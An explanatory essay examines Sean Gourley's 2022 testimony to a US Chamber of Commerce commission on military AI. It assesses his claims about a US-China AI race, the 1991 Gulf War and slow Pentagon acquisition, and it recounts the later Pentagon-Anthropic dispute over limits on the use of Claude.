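# Sean Gourley on military AI: his testimony and public arguments

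## Who Sean Gourley is and where he testified

Sean Gourley is a physicist and entrepreneur from New Zealand who founded Primer, which sells language-analysis software, mostly to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries. He has argued publicly that artificial intelligence will decide future wars, that the United States buys it too slowly to stay ahead of China, and that the first AI conflict is over information and has already begun. He made much of this case in Washington on 21 July 2022, in testimony to a commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association. The Chamber called the event a hearing, but it was not a congressional hearing.

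### From insurgencies to software

Gourley studied physics at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2022), he recalled that he and his supervisor, Neil Johnson, studied financial markets and the growth of fungal networks before they turned to war. The Iraq war was under way, and blogs and social media had begun to provide data that earlier researchers never had. With other graduate students, he set out to model how insurgent groups behave. Journals told him the work was political science. He completed his PhD in 2006. According to a biography from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the research later appeared on the cover of *Nature*.

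Gourley drew on the research to argue that an army should strike midsize groups before they grow into large ones. He said small groups are too numerous to be worth chasing, and large ones should stay intact because they hold land, manage money and will eventually be the ones to negotiate with. He held that soldiers on the ground cannot see this pattern, which appears only in aggregated data.

In 2005 and 2006 Gourley briefed officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, who were about to leave for Iraq. His team also briefed Iraq's ambassador, its deputy prime minister, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Other Rhodes scholars made the introductions. Gourley told Physics Today that he thought the work had had an impact, but he named no operation or policy that changed because of it.

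Gourley traces his move into business to the end of one of these briefings. As he left the Pentagon, he saw people he took for contractors and thought they were probably selling something officers could use, while he had brought only a theory. He moved to Silicon Valley in 2008 with no more than a few thousand dollars, and in 2009 he co-founded Quid, where he was chief technology officer. Quid's software used network mathematics to turn large amounts of data into visual maps users could explore. Another company later bought Quid. Gourley started Primer in 2015.

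### What Primer sells

Intelligence agencies collect far more speech and text than their analysts can go through. Primer's software takes in radio audio, documents, emails and other material with no fixed format, and pulls out the items an analyst has asked for.

In 2022, Gourley described a method for training a model to recognise weapons. It starts with a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in a sentence from internet-scale text. People then mark thousands of examples by hand as weapons or not weapons, and the model learns to recognise weapons from this labelled data.

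Gourley's usual example was the war in Ukraine, where Russian troops were talking over unencrypted radio. An agency without software would need thousands of people to listen to soldiers who, he said, "do talk a lot about coffee". Software can transcribe and translate the intercepts, then direct the analyst to conversations about weapons, places or calls to action. He called its performance on this material "mind-blowing", but gave the magazine no error rates. In another example, an analyst who needs a briefing on a new terrorist organisation presses a button and gets something like a Wikipedia page, with references, to edit. Gourley said doing this by hand took a day or a week.

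About 70 per cent of Primer's clients in 2022 were in defence and intelligence. The rest were commercial, including Walmart, which used the software to work out what shoppers thought about drinks. Gourley said the company had separate American and British entities for staff with security clearances, and operations in Australia and Singapore.

### The Chamber of Commerce hearing, July 2022

The Chamber set up its Commission on AI Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation in 2022 to advise policymakers. Former members of Congress John Delaney, a Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a Republican, chaired it, and its ten other members came from universities, think tanks and companies such as IBM, Salesforce and Bank of America. The commission could recommend laws but not pass them. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), it heard 87 witnesses at five hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto,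 London and Washington.

In its public call for the Washington session, *Artificial Intelligence Commission on Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation (Washington, DC)* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce promised to make every effort to fit in those who wished to speak, for about ten minutes each. The agenda in the Chamber's *Livestream* (2022) lists Gourley on the second of two national security panels, at 3:45 p.m., with Colin Carroll of Applied Intuition, Ryan Lewis of SRI Ventures and Mark Elszy of Dataiku. Gourley, Carroll and Elszy worked for technology companies, and Lewis worked for an investor in them.

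In *AI in Warfare*, his testimony notes, Gourley (2022) told the commission that AI was a "third offset", that the United States was in an arms race with China over it, and that the Pentagon's acquisition system could cause the country to lose. An offset is a military technology meant to give its holder such a large advantage that an opponent's existing strengths matter little. Gourley counts nuclear weapons as the first offset and stealth and precision weapons as the second, and the Pentagon was using the phrase "third offset" before he was. Acquisition is the whole process of deciding what the Pentagon needs, then funding, buying and fielding it, so a complaint about slow acquisition covers much more than slow contracts.

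Gourley's definition of an offset is stronger than the usual one. On a podcast recorded the week after the hearing, Tech'ed Up's *China Could Win a War in 72 Hours*, he described an offset as a jump so great that whoever has the technology "would just win", and quickly. Much of his case depends on this guarantee of a quick victory, but a technology can make an enemy's tanks less useful without guaranteeing one.

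He also spoke there about information operations, which are organised attempts to change what a population believes or pays attention to, using true or false material. He contrasted these with "kinetic", or physical, action.

Gourley had a commercial stake in what he recommended. He asked the government to buy AI faster, and from smaller companies, while running Primer, a small company that sold it AI. That does not make him wrong, and a supplier sees delays that an outsider would miss, but it is a reason to want other evidence for his figures. Primer also used the testimony in its marketing. The published notes include pictures of a Primer product and an invitation to contact the company, and Defense One's *AI In Warfare*, a sign-up page on a defence news site, offered them as reading.

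### What the commission made of it

Gourley's testimony had little effect on the Chamber's own account of national security. Writing for the Chamber soon after the hearing, Richards (2022) drew six recommendations from it, on subjects including patents, intellectual property theft and the supply of talent. He quoted Carroll, who was on Gourley's panel, on immigration, but did not mention Gourley.

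The commission published its findings in March 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Report and Recommendations* (2023) lists Gourley as a witness, but its chapter on national security quotes two speakers from the earlier panel, not him. The report is more cautious than his testimony. It sets out the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and calls for more concrete guidance on applying them. It recommends that the United States lead work on an international code of conduct, hold AI-enabled weapons to existing international law, and invest heavily in testing, since machine-learning systems "often fail in unpredictable and unknowable ways". It also calls for the Pentagon to stop weapons programmes from hoarding their data, and for NATO countries to open their defence investment to one another's companies.

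The commission agreed with Gourley on acquisition and called for a more streamlined process, but it disagreed with him about China. Gourley had told the commission that close ties between China's defence and technology sectors let China field AI faster. The commission responded that fears of this model decisively overtaking American private enterprise were "misplaced", and that the United States did not need to reform its own model radically.

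### The House hearing, July 2023

A year later Congress held a hearing on the same subject, and the two are easy to run together: at each, the founder of a company that sold AI to the Pentagon warned about losing to China. On 18 July 2023 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, under its chairman Mike Gallagher, spent an hour and a half on AI on the battlefield. The official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), lists three witnesses:

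- Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels data for training AI
- Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who thought generative AI was moving the advantage back towards the United States
- Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, who wanted faster purchasing together with proper evaluation

Gourley was not a witness, and he was no longer running Primer. On 19 April 2023, Primer announced in *Introducing our New CEO* that he had decided to step down and that Sean Moriarty, a former head of Ticketmaster, was taking over immediately.

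Wang proposed a five-part plan called "AI Overmatch". He said the government should spend more on AI, test every AI system against the Pentagon's ethical principles, and train the Pentagon's workforce to use AI. It should also collect the data that American military hardware produces and label it in one central store. He put that data at more than 22 terabytes a day and said most of it went to waste. Finally, he wanted Congress to fund new "pathfinder" projects, saying none had begun since Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme then more than six years old. Wang's company, Scale, already sold data labelling to the government and was building a platform for evaluating AI models, so he had the same kind of stake in his advice as Gourley.

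Both men thought that whoever put AI to military use fastest would win and that data was a main ingredient, but they disagreed about who had the better supply. Gourley gave the advantage to China because he thought it could put far more people to work labelling data. Wang called military data "a jump ball" and thought the United States could build a lasting lead, because its larger fleet generates more data than that of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Since Gourley was comparing the number of workers and Wang the amount of data recorded, a country could well be ahead on one measure and behind on the other.

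Their views of the Pentagon differed more. Gourley's chief complaint was slow acquisition, which is not among Wang's five points. When Representative William Keating asked about it, Wang spoke of "immense strides" and named two fast routes that he said were working, the Tradewinds programme and the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings commercial technology into the military. He wanted Congress to increase its support for both. Wang also wanted the buying process to include a test of whether each system behaves as it should. In his notes, Gourley discusses official checks only as a source of delay, though he had in mind security approvals, which serve a different purpose from Wang's test.

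Wang told the subcommittee that China was on track to spend roughly three times as much on AI that year as the US government. He named no source when he spoke, and Representative Richard McCormick pointed out that the comparison leaves out private investment. Wang agreed that American private spending was "incredible" but said the gap remained in military AI, where the PLA spent 1 to 2 per cent of its budget and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. That is ten to one as a share of budget, which comes to three to one in money only if the PLA's budget is about three-tenths the size of the Pentagon's. By then Wang had used the three-to-one ratio both for all government spending on AI and for military AI spending alone.

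Wang made the three-to-one claim; Gourley's testimony a year earlier has no such figure. Gourley told Tech'ed Up that China was "investing massively" but gave no number, and in his notes he measured the race by research papers, chips, labelling capacity and speed of deployment.

### Where his views are recorded

The Chamber's commission is the only body Gourley is known to have testified to. The O'Reilly biography lists a briefing to Central Command and an address to the United Nations in Vienna, but no appearance before Congress.

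Gourley's other public arguments are in interviews, podcasts and talks, where he speaks more loosely than in the testimony. The testimony is available in an edited form. Primer posted his opening remarks on its blog on 22 July 2022, the day after the hearing, with a link to the full notes. These are his speaking notes as Primer laid them out. The company did not check them closely, and a paragraph about algorithms appears twice, the second time under the heading "Computing Power". What he said at the hearing may have differed. Niki Christoff, the podcast's host, had heard him speak there and remembered a passage about tanks painted in unusual colours to confuse surveillance, whereas the notes describe China disguising tanks as construction vehicles.

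## His case that AI will decide wars and that China could win the race

Gourley told the Chamber's commission that nuclear weapons ended the Second World War and that in 1991 stealth and precision weapons let the United States defeat Iraq's army, then the sixth most powerful in the world, in less than 72 hours. He expected AI to have as profound an effect as both combined. On Tech'ed Up, he concluded that a country that fails to win the AI arms race is "liable to be beaten in 72 hours".

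This is an argument by analogy. Gourley doesn't explain here how AI would make a war last three days, so his argument depends on whether the earlier offsets worked as he says and whether AI resembles them.

### How long the 1991 war lasted

The war with Iraq took much longer than 72 hours. *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, puts the air campaign at 43 days, from 17 January to 28 February 1991, with the main ground campaign taking up only the last 100 hours. Before the air campaign began, the United States and its allies had spent five months moving forces to the Gulf, according to the Hoover Institution.

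A kinder reading of Gourley's 72 hours is that he may have been counting from the start of the ground attack. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), that attack began on the morning of 24 February, and by the morning of the 27th American armour had wiped out the force blocking its way, which included Iraq's elite Republican Guard. But Gourley did not say that he meant this, and bombing had already destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the area before the ground attack started.

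It is also unclear how much credit stealth and precision weapons deserve. Only 8 per cent of the munitions by weight were guided, and GAO judged many of the Pentagon's and manufacturers' claims for the new weapons to be overstated or impossible to verify. But weight is a poor measure, because one accurate bomb can do the work of many inaccurate ones. CNA, a research organisation in Virginia, calculated that laser-guided bombs hit bridges 60 per cent of the time, and unguided bombs less than one time in 14. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked the auditors for implying that the new weapons did no better than older and cheaper ones. Precision weapons were a large advance, but they did not shorten the war to three days.

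Biddle argued that better equipment could not fully explain why the coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops. Two US Marine divisions fought mainly in 1960s tanks, without the Army's thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks also survived the bombing, and Republican Guard units fought back. Biddle thought that Iraqi troops made mistakes that let the new weapons work as well as they did on a test range, and that without those mistakes coalition casualties would probably have reached or passed the much higher pre-war forecasts. If he is right, we can learn little from 1991 about a war between two competent armed forces.

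Later wars, and some earlier ones, fit Gourley's argument even less well. The United States had nuclear weapons throughout the Korean and Vietnam wars and won neither quickly. It had stealth and precision weapons when it occupied Iraq in 2003, and insurgents fought on for years. Gourley studied those insurgents in his doctoral research.

### The Pentagon's version of the third offset

When the Pentagon took up the phrase in 2014, it meant something less dramatic. In a note that November, CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, described the "third offset strategy", led by deputy defence secretary Robert Work, as an attempt to repeat earlier successes in turning new technology into military advantage. In this account, the first offset was the nuclear-armed force that the United States built early in the Cold War, and the second was a set of technologies from the 1970s and 1980s that included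 stealth and precision strike. Both were meant to counter the Soviet bloc's larger armies, but neither was tested against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe because none took place.

Gourley dated the first offset earlier, to 1945, and the second later, to 1991, presenting both as quick victories rather than deterrents. Robert Work also considered AI and autonomous machines central, but he wanted new ways of organising and fighting alongside them. Some of his colleagues did not mind which technology proved most useful, as long as commanders had a plan for using it.

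### Drone swarms, dogfights and Ukraine

In Gourley's examples, AI coordinates many cheap machines against a few expensive ones. On Tech'ed Up he said that a country could beat the American F-35 fighter without building a faster aircraft, by sending 10,000 unmanned drones to destroy the jet's ability to aim and then fly into its engines. In 1News' *Drones, AI key to future wars* (2025), the target was an aircraft carrier and its escorts in the South China Sea. Gourley did not explain how small drones would catch a jet that flies much faster and higher.

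China has tested drone swarms, though on a far smaller scale. According to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Chinese state television showed a test that January in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones at once.

Gourley also cited AlphaDogfight, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which algorithms fought human fighter pilots in simulated battles. He told 1News that it was "not even close" and that the machines were faster and took risks people would not. He concluded that machines fly aeroplanes better than humans, and that the next step was to fly 1,000 or 100,000 of them together. The trials support a narrower conclusion, because a simulator can leave out much of the difficulty of air combat. GAO found that in 1991 cloud, smoke and even humidity seriously degraded aircraft sensors,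 and pilots reported that they could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck. In real combat, an algorithm would also have to find its enemy in such conditions.

Gourley draws some of his evidence from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 he told the commission that computer vision on commercial drones was picking out camouflaged Russian vehicles, and that other software was combining intercepted radio with social media videos to follow Russian troops. In February 2025 he still called the use of AI in Ukraine "very early". After talking to Ukrainian defence technology ministers, he expected much more of it within 12 months, with computers taking over from human operators.

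That forecast has proved fairly accurate. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes the Bumblebee, a Ukrainian drone that uses AI to steer itself in the last stage of an attack. It had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and has made thousands since. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Some Lancets contain smuggled Nvidia modules for autonomous targeting. Open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024.

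None of this brought either side a quick victory, and the war was in its fifth year when Ruzic wrote. Gourley did tell the commission that neither side was widely regarded as an AI superpower, and he could reply that the war doesn't test his claim because both sides have AI. But by that reasoning, a war between the United States and China wouldn't test it either, since they both have AI too.

### Comparing the United States and China

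Gourley divided AI into four components to judge who was winning. A year later, in *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, Kitchen (2023) made a similar comparison for the House hearing.

| Component | Gourley, July 2022 | Kitchen, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | US ahead, but the gap is closing | US ahead |
| Computing power | US ahead, unless China takes Taiwan | Even a year earlier, now moving towards the US |
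| Data | China ahead | China ahead a year earlier, but its lead may be shrinking |
| Deployment | China ahead | Not compared |

Gourley credited each country with two components but did not weigh them equally. He told the commission that speed would determine the winner, and that algorithms, chips and data are no use to a soldier until someone builds them into working equipment. By that reasoning, China had the more important advantages.

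**Algorithms.** Gourley based his view of the closing gap on research papers. He said Chinese institutions produced 2 or 3 per cent of the important AI papers each month when he was starting Primer, and close to 20 per cent six years later. He did not say who decided which papers were important. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot in January 2025, which fitted the trend and, as 1News noted, called the dominance of American firms into question. In military AI, the United States was still ahead in April 2026. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Defense News that academics openly acknowledge in their published work that China cannot currently close the overall gap. But one Taiwan-based analyst thought China might have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms.

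**Computing power.** Gourley compared advanced chips to fuel, which a country secures before it goes to war. China could domestically make fewer than one in 20 of the most advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Gourley said China's weakness in chips would disappear if it invaded Taiwan and secured TSMC's output and engineers. By his argument, China has a reason to attack Taiwan as well as a reason to hold back. He also assumes that TSMC's factories and staff would still be able to make chips after an invasion.

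Kitchen had worried about the same dependence in 2022 and called hardware a "jump ball", because the companies that make the best American-designed chips are within China's reach. He became more confident as Washington restricted China's access to those chips. The restrictions have not fully worked. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, reports a scandal over the diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Horacio Rozanski, who heads the defence contractor Booz Allen, said these were the kind of chips a military would use to add AI to its targeting networks.

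Gourley's case was weakest on data. The extra labellers he had in mind were China's "50 cent army", a nickname for people paid to post pro-government comments online. But he also said that labelling takes subject-matter experts, such as people who can tell a tank from a missile launcher in drone footage, and a large number of online commentators does not supply many such experts. Kitchen pointed out that many new AI models learn from the open internet, which reduces the advantage China gets from data on its own people. Combat also produces data. According to Ruzic, each Lancet strike gives the manufacturer information it can use in the next production run. China's forces have little recent combat to learn from.

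Gourley inferred China's lead in deployment from the close ties between its defence and technology sectors, but he named no AI weapon that China had fielded first. Ruzic also thinks the Chinese system favours speed. Ruzic relies on outward signs, such as military exercises and published doctrine, because outsiders cannot see how Chinese military institutions work.

American officials have since become more worried. According to Trevithick, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said in December 2026 that over the past year the PLA had been adding AI to the network that connects China's sensors to its weapons "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". The United States has also been deploying AI. In April Malcolm Davis, an Australian defence analyst, told Defense News that American and Israeli forces were using it to identify targets and plan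 missions in the war with Iran. No Priors' *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026) covers GenAI.mil, a platform through which the Pentagon is giving generative AI to millions of its employees. There is good evidence that China is speeding up, but much less evidence that it deploys military AI faster than the United States overall.

### Does the best AI win?

In October 2022 Gourley told Physics Today that the best AI "wins the battles, and will win the war". But three months earlier he had told the commission that an opponent with inferior AI could beat the United States by getting that AI to its troops sooner. The two claims cannot both be general rules, and the earlier one fits the evidence better.

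In *Primer's Sean Gourley*, an interview with The Sunday Times, Gourley called AI the biggest change to war since the internal combustion engine. Others think organisation matters more than technology. In 1940 France and Germany both had thousands of tanks, and Germany won in about six weeks largely because of how it used them. Biddle's study of 1991 also suggests that how much a new weapon helps depends on the skill of both sides. Ruzic applies this argument to AI and thinks the American problem is institutional rather than technological. Russia has worse access to chips, but it tests weapons in battle and changes them within weeks.

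The PLA may overlook the importance of training, as Gourley does. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) criticised it for learning from the 1991 Gulf War that technology had transformed war while paying too little attention to training. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Defense News that PLA leaders particularly value AI for decision-making because most of their people have no battlefield experience. If Biddle is right, software will only partly make up for that inexperience. The PLA's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep that promise.

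Gourley could accept most of this, because his main complaint is that the American military is badly organised to adopt AI. But he would have to give up the idea that AI guarantees a quick victory, and therefore the 72-hour claim.

### Can either country keep a lead?

AI may also spread too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that an adversary doesn't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because it can copy the logic of the publicly available models they are built on. It can do this through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese researchers have reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

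An offset in Gourley's sense works against an opponent that lacks the technology, and China already has AI. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and Gourley himself told the commission that AI technology can become obsolete within six months.

He could reply that a copied model does not come with the chips to run it, the drones to carry it or officers who know how to use it. This is a good reply, but it means a lasting lead would come more from manufacturing and organisation than from having the best AI.

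### Does talk of a race make war more likely?

The podcast Computer Says Maybe argues that powerful people in the United States created the idea of an all-or-nothing AI race, and that this idea now brings money and political influence to a few technology giants. Gourley has had a financial stake of his own, first through Primer and now, according to the NZ Herald's *Markets with Madison*, as an investor in drones.

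A more serious objection is that believing in the race could help start a war. Gourley says a country without the winning technology is "effectively defeated before a conflict even starts". If both governments believe this, each has a reason to attack before the other gets too far ahead. One former White House official has called for the United States to prepare for scenarios that include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

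Fast-moving AI weapons would also leave less time to stop a crisis from growing. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, asked how anyone would control escalation or end a war at superhuman speed. Rounds, who wants the United States to stay ahead, warned that AI in targeting networks meant war "could happen a lot more quickly".

Beall (2025) told a House committee that there is a second race, towards AI far more capable than people, and that it sets humanity against "our own creation". On this view, a country could beat China and still lose the second race. Others want the United States and China to agree on limits. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, suggests steps their governments could take on acceptable military uses. Such limits would not require either country to stop buying AI.

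Gourley answers worries about the race by arguing that winning it prevents war, and he told the NZ Herald that AI supremacy is the only way to deter one. On Tech'ed Up he said that if Americans kept debating the ethics of working on defence, China would soon decide for them how to use AI in war. By 2025 he was giving similar advice to New Zealand, his home country, telling the NZ Herald that the country could remain independent if it made "massive investments in defence".

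But the two countries have so far relied on a form of deterrence that works only while neither side is supreme. Rounds credited about 70 years of relative peace to mutually assured destruction, in which each side knows that the other could destroy it. Nuclear deterrence also limits what either side could win in 72 hours, because a country that lost its fleet in three days would still have its nuclear weapons. Gourley could respond that AI might eventually help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces first. If so, he would be right to fear losing the race, but each side would also have a stronger reason to strike before the other was ready.

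## His case that the Pentagon buys AI too slowly

Gourley's complaint about acquisition holds even without a 72-hour war. If AI gives even a modest advantage, an army that gets the software years late loses part of it.

### How a purchase works, and where it stalls

A purchase begins when some part of the military states a need, which then has to be included in a budget that the Pentagon plans far in advance. In late 2025, officials were finishing the budget that would reach Congress in February 2026 and pay for the year from October 2026 to September 2027 (War on the Rocks, 2025). Anyone who thought of a new use for AI just after they finished would normally have to wait for the next budget, with money from October 2027 at the earliest.

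Once the money is in place, officials choose a supplier and sign a contract. The software also needs security approval before a soldier or an analyst can use it. Cloud software has to pass FedRAMP, the US government's security certification programme for cloud services. Each agency then has to grant an Authority to Operate (ATO), its formal approval for the software to run on its networks.

In his 2022 testimony, Gourley criticised every stage after the first. He said a new programme could wait three years or more for funding. Prime contractors, the large, established companies that hold main contracts directly with the government, can survive the wait, but he said smaller companies were going out of business. He thought the rules had evolved to suit the primes, which have had years to learn the paperwork. People therefore tell start-ups with excellent engineers to avoid defence. Gourley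 thought this advice was reasonable, because the company with the best technology does not necessarily win. In his notes, he does not name any company that closed while waiting or any contract that went to a worse product.

Citing the government's own estimates, Gourley said FedRAMP security certification could take up to two years and cost $2.25 million on average, plus $1 million a year to maintain. That comes to about $7.25 million over five years. A prime contractor can spread this across billions in sales, but a start-up has to find the money before it has sold anything. He said an authority to operate (ATO) took from six months, for simple software on less secret systems, to several years, for complex software on highly classified ones. Agencies also ignored each other's approvals, so after the Defense Intelligence Agency had spent about 12 months reviewing a product, the CIA would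 begin its own review.

Two agencies may have good reason to check software separately, since their networks and enemies differ. But the second agency could accept the first one's test results and check only what is different about its own network. This would save months without removing any safeguard, so duplicate testing is the easiest of Gourley's complaints to act on.

### What a three-year cycle does to AI

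Take Gourley's six months as the time between one generation of AI and the next, and suppose that a buyer fixes the design on the day the purchase begins. With a three-year cycle, troops receive a system that is already six generations old. With a one-year cycle, theirs is two generations old. If each buyer starts the next purchase only when the last one arrives, the systems keep ageing in the meantime:

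| Buying cycle | Age on delivery | Age just before its replacement arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 6 generations | 12 generations |
| One year | 2 generations | 4 generations |

If two rival countries with equally good technology take delivery on the same day, the faster buyer's system is four generations newer. The slower buyer's technology must be four generations ahead for the two systems to be level, and further ahead for its system to be newer. That four-generation lead is the difference between the two cycles divided by the length of a generation, or (3 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 4.

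That lead is two years, however long a generation lasts. This helps Gourley's case, because his figure of six months per generation is doubtful. Three months after the hearing, he told Physics Today that the dominant neural network designs would change within three years, which is a much slower pace. The figure affects how many generations apart the two systems are, but not which is newer.

Two years is a long lead in AI. The Cipher Brief reported in 2026 that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to seven months, or about one generation. If China took one year to buy AI and the United States took three, China would field systems roughly three generations newer, despite its weaker models. But procurement times vary within each country, and newer systems are not always better.

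Software can also be updated after the purchase begins, which the example doesn't allow for. Suppose the contract lets the supplier send a new model every six months, and the agency takes three months to approve each one. The troops have nothing until the first delivery, but after that they never use a model more than nine months old, however long the original purchase took. If the agency instead takes 12 months to review each update, every model is two generations old when it arrives. Continuous updates therefore weaken Gourley's point about funding cycles and strengthen his point about ATOs, because an agency goes through the funding process once but may repeat the security review for every update.

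### Companies that would not sell

On Tech'ed Up, Gourley also criticised technology companies, saying that many had ignored defence and hoped someone else would take care of it while they went on selling ads. He understood why a company with customers all over the world doesn't want to pick sides, and he saw nothing wrong with having customers in China. But he called it untenable for an American company to sell to China while refusing to sell defence technology to its own government. He admitted that selling to one government might make it harder to sell to the other, but did not say how a company should deal with that.

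Gourley said that China's large companies each have a Communist Party member on their board and must move into defence when told to. He did not ask Washington to copy this, but said American companies had a "duty" to take part. But he also said the race was about protecting freedom of belief and discussion. In a free country, engineers may decline to work on weapons, sometimes for reasons unrelated to China.

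The best-known refusal came from Google. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find threats in drone video, which analysts had been watching for up to sixteen hours a day. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and Google chose not to renew its contract. The programme continued with other suppliers. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, had more than 50,000 users by May 2026, according to *Written Statement for the Record* by the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026).

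Large AI companies no longer avoid working with the Pentagon. In 2025 it awarded four of them contracts worth up to $800 million in total. The Intercept sued for contract records, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, by its reporter Sam Biddle (2026), describes a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Michael (2026), told Congress in *Science and Technology Posture* about agreements with eight American companies to put AI on Secret and Top Secret networks. Gourley has largely got what he wanted on this point, and the debate is now about the terms on which companies sell AI to the military.

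### Anthropic and the limits on use

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was the first company to put a leading model on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

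In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

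The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

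On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

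Dees (2026) argues in *A retired general's warning* that a military that rents AI gives a few private companies "effective veto power" over how it fights. He wants the government to invest in open models that it can inspect and change itself. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that treating American AI companies as supply chain risks was "a strategic gift to Beijing". Gourley's 2022 argument doesn't support either side very well, because he was criticising companies that refused to sell to the Pentagon at all, whereas Anthropic sold to it and refused two uses.

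The removal showed how quickly the Pentagon can replace a model. On 10 September, about six months after the order, Michael told reporters that roughly 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. Having several suppliers matters more when a three-year purchase can tie the military to one that has fallen behind.

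### The case for buying more carefully

Some of the steps that slow a purchase protect the people who pay for the product and use it. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), Amos Toh and Julia Gledhill defend three such safeguards: data on production costs, competition between suppliers, and independent testing. Toh works at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, and Gledhill at the Stimson Center, a security think tank.

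Since 1962 the law has required contractors to certify their costs on larger contracts. Congress has raised the threshold from $100,000 to $2 million, and in 2025 both chambers proposed raising it to $10 million. Toh and Gledhill point out that the Pentagon's inspector general has issued more than 20 reports of overcharging since 1998. In one case Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser. Toh and Gledhill found little evidence that cost data requirements or testing cause the delays, since most Pentagon contracts don't require such data and some contractors cause delays by withholding it.

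Their best example is an Army headset. In 2018 the Army made an agreement with Microsoft worth $22 billion using an "other transaction", a fast type of contract exempt from the cost-data rules and normal competition. Four years later, auditors found that officials still had not defined how good the headset had to be for soldiers to accept it. Most of the soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment. Despite the fast contract, the Army had no effective prototype after seven years and $1.5 billion.

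Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The New Iron Triangle* gives a further reason to test AI. It argues that war is so uncertain and full of deception that representative data is very hard to find, which makes military AI more likely to fail in unexpected ways. It cites cases in which Patriot air defence missiles hit friendly forces after operators trusted the automation too much and lacked the tools and training to step in. Testing need not mean buying slowly, and Mahmoudian asked the House subcommittee for both speed and proper evaluation.

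In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, the defence analysts Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the Pentagon's existing buying system limits fraud but has raised costs and delayed delivery, and still often produces faulty equipment. They think falling behind is now a greater danger than overspending.

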